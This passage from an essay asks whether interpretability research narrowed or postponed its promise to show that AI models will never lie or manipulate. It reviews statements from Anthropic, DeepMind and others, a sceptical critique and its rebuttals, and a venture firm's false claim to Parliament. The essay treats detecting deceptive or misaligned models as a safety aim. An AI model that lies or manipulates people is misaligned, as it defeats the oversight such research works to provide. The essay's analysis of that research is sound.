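
The newest work of 2026 mostly fits the pragmatic pattern. Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens may be useful for safety, but neither is a way to establish what a model will never do.

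| Who and when | Property promised or sought | Condition | Stated confidence | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, September 2022; Olah, May 2023 | A model will never lie or manipulate people | Solve superposition and, from 2023, scalability | "Significant chance of not working" (2023) | Baseline |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Reliably safe systems | Interpretability is one of several approaches | Most optimistic about a mixed approach | Broader plan, same period |
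| Anthropic, January 2024 | Progress in three areas over the coming months | Builds on dictionary learning | No clear evidence of having found all features | Research plan, neither |
| Olah, in Anthropic's update, July 2024 | Mechanistic understanding of networks | Five more hurdles | Much cause for optimism | Postponed |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Detect most problems, later a full "MRI for AI" | Faster research and enough time | 2027 as a goal; a strong bet on five to ten years | Narrowed, with dates |
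| Nanda, May 2025 | A better chance of catching misaligned AI | Several imperfect safeguards together | Doubts that any current approach will be highly reliable | Narrowed |
| Google DeepMind, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025 | Progress on particular safety problems | Success on proxy tasks | More promising than full reverse-engineering | Narrowed |
| Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025 | Full understanding of networks | Stricter tests, then larger models | "Might not even be possible" | Postponed, without a guarantee about behaviour |
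| Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026 | Find concepts a model is ready to express | Need not solve superposition first | Such concepts are a small part of processing | Narrower in scope |

The safety claim is better described as narrowed than postponed. None of the later statements in the table repeats the full promise that a model will never lie, and the researchers who made firmer promises about safety in practice promised to detect problems rather than rule them out. Some researchers have postponed the scientific goal behind the claim, which was to understand the whole network, and others have dropped it.

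### A decade of hype, or ordinary science

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) took a harsher view, arguing that new findings had regularly caused excitement but none had held up over time. They judged the returns from more than a decade of research "roughly nonexistent". If they are right, it matters little whether the safety claim was narrowed or postponed, because the approach itself is mistaken.

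They compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. An advanced model takes up terabytes, and they doubted that anyone could explain its behaviour in a paragraph. If that were possible, the model probably wouldn't need to be so large. A shorter explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The point about unusual cases counts against any safety claim based on a simplified account. But the demand for a one-paragraph explanation is much stricter than what the researchers had in mind. In 2019, Olah imagined an explanation as long as the Linux kernel. In 2023, he compared the study of features and circuits to the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians rarely work directly from axioms, but they can use them to check higher-level claims. He likewise wanted researchers to build larger concepts on top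 of circuits.

He also had a reason for working from the bottom up. Researchers who start from a plausible theory can easily find evidence for it, even when it is wrong. For example, just before an image network detects a dog's head, it may have separate detectors for the snout, fur and eyes. A probe trained to find dogs' heads in that earlier layer would work very well, because those parts together predict a head. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer already has a dog-head feature.

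Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures is uneven. It includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a decision but don't attempt to reverse-engineer the network, and the BERT illusion, which researchers published as a warning about their own methods. Sparse autoencoders and a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla are better examples. The researchers in that study spent months finding the parts of the model involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

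Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended representation engineering as an alternative, in which researchers study and change patterns of activity across many neurons without first finding circuits. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment later that year used a method of this kind. Its success shows the value of looking inside models, but it supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's choice of method at least as much as it supports interpretability as researchers understood it in 2022. When the DeepMind team announced its change of direction, one long-time sceptic commented under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable".

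Defenders can reply that scientists are supposed to name an obstacle, attack it and then find the next one. Gao expected researchers to discover flaws in their measurements as they improved them, and called this "par for the course for a healthy research field". Another commenter under the DeepMind post said that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and that a rule requiring research to produce results within ten years would have served them badly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence from Stanford, lists improvements that interpretability has already brought to AI, such as better vision models. These improvements count against the charge that interpretability has produced nothing useful, but better vision models are not evidence that a model is safe.

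The defence works well for the superposition hypothesis. Researchers made a specific proposal, built a method to test it and reported where it failed. A healthy field should also resolve some of its obstacles, and the record on that is mixed. Olah reported very significant progress on superposition in July 2024, but 17 months later the DeepMind team still listed superposition, especially across layers, among the reasons that near-complete reverse-engineering seemed far out of reach.

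Postponement is harder to defend for the safety claim, because developers have to make release decisions even if the science isn't ready. Physicists can wait decades for an answer, but an audit completed after a model's release is of little use. Amodei gave this reason for urgency, and the DeepMind team gave it for wanting results within about ten years. Both can accept that postponement is normal in science and still need a narrower claim in the meantime.

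### The claim that the black box was solved

Outside the field, at least one organization claimed far more than the researchers had. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for open-source AI in its *Written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry. It acknowledged that supporters of AI safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but said that recent advances had "resolved this issue" and thereby ensured the integrity of open-source models.

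The statement was false. At the time, researchers could find readable features in some layers of some models, but nobody could fully explain how any large language model reached its answers. Even a full explanation wouldn't guarantee that a model was safe, since it might show that the model was dangerous.

Stephen Casper published *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day Anthropic released its results on Claude 3 Sonnet. He praised the experiments but thought Anthropic's paper fell short of what he had predicted. He had begun to worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach to interpretability better than practical safety work did. Researchers then argued about who was to blame.

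A reader thought it unfair to link Anthropic to the firm's statement. Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, although "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The person who replied agreed that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much was left to do, but argued that misconceptions in government have to come from somewhere, and that headline claims about interpretable features in large models probably contribute. They added that researchers could write more defensively, though this might not be worth the effort. Another participant disagreed, arguing that the firm was lying to governments and had not been misled by Anthropic.

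The firm is responsible for what it told Parliament, and nothing Anthropic had published supported the word "resolved". Still, Olah's remark shows how easily people can misunderstand a postponed claim. Researchers understand that losing the scariest roadblock lets them start on the next problems, but someone who doesn't know about those problems may think the work is nearly finished. Another commenter thought that people systematically overrated Anthropic's interpretability results, and considered this overconfidence especially harmful in a field that is supposed to detect subtle and dangerous failures. The commenter also thought Anthropic's team could do more to prevent it.
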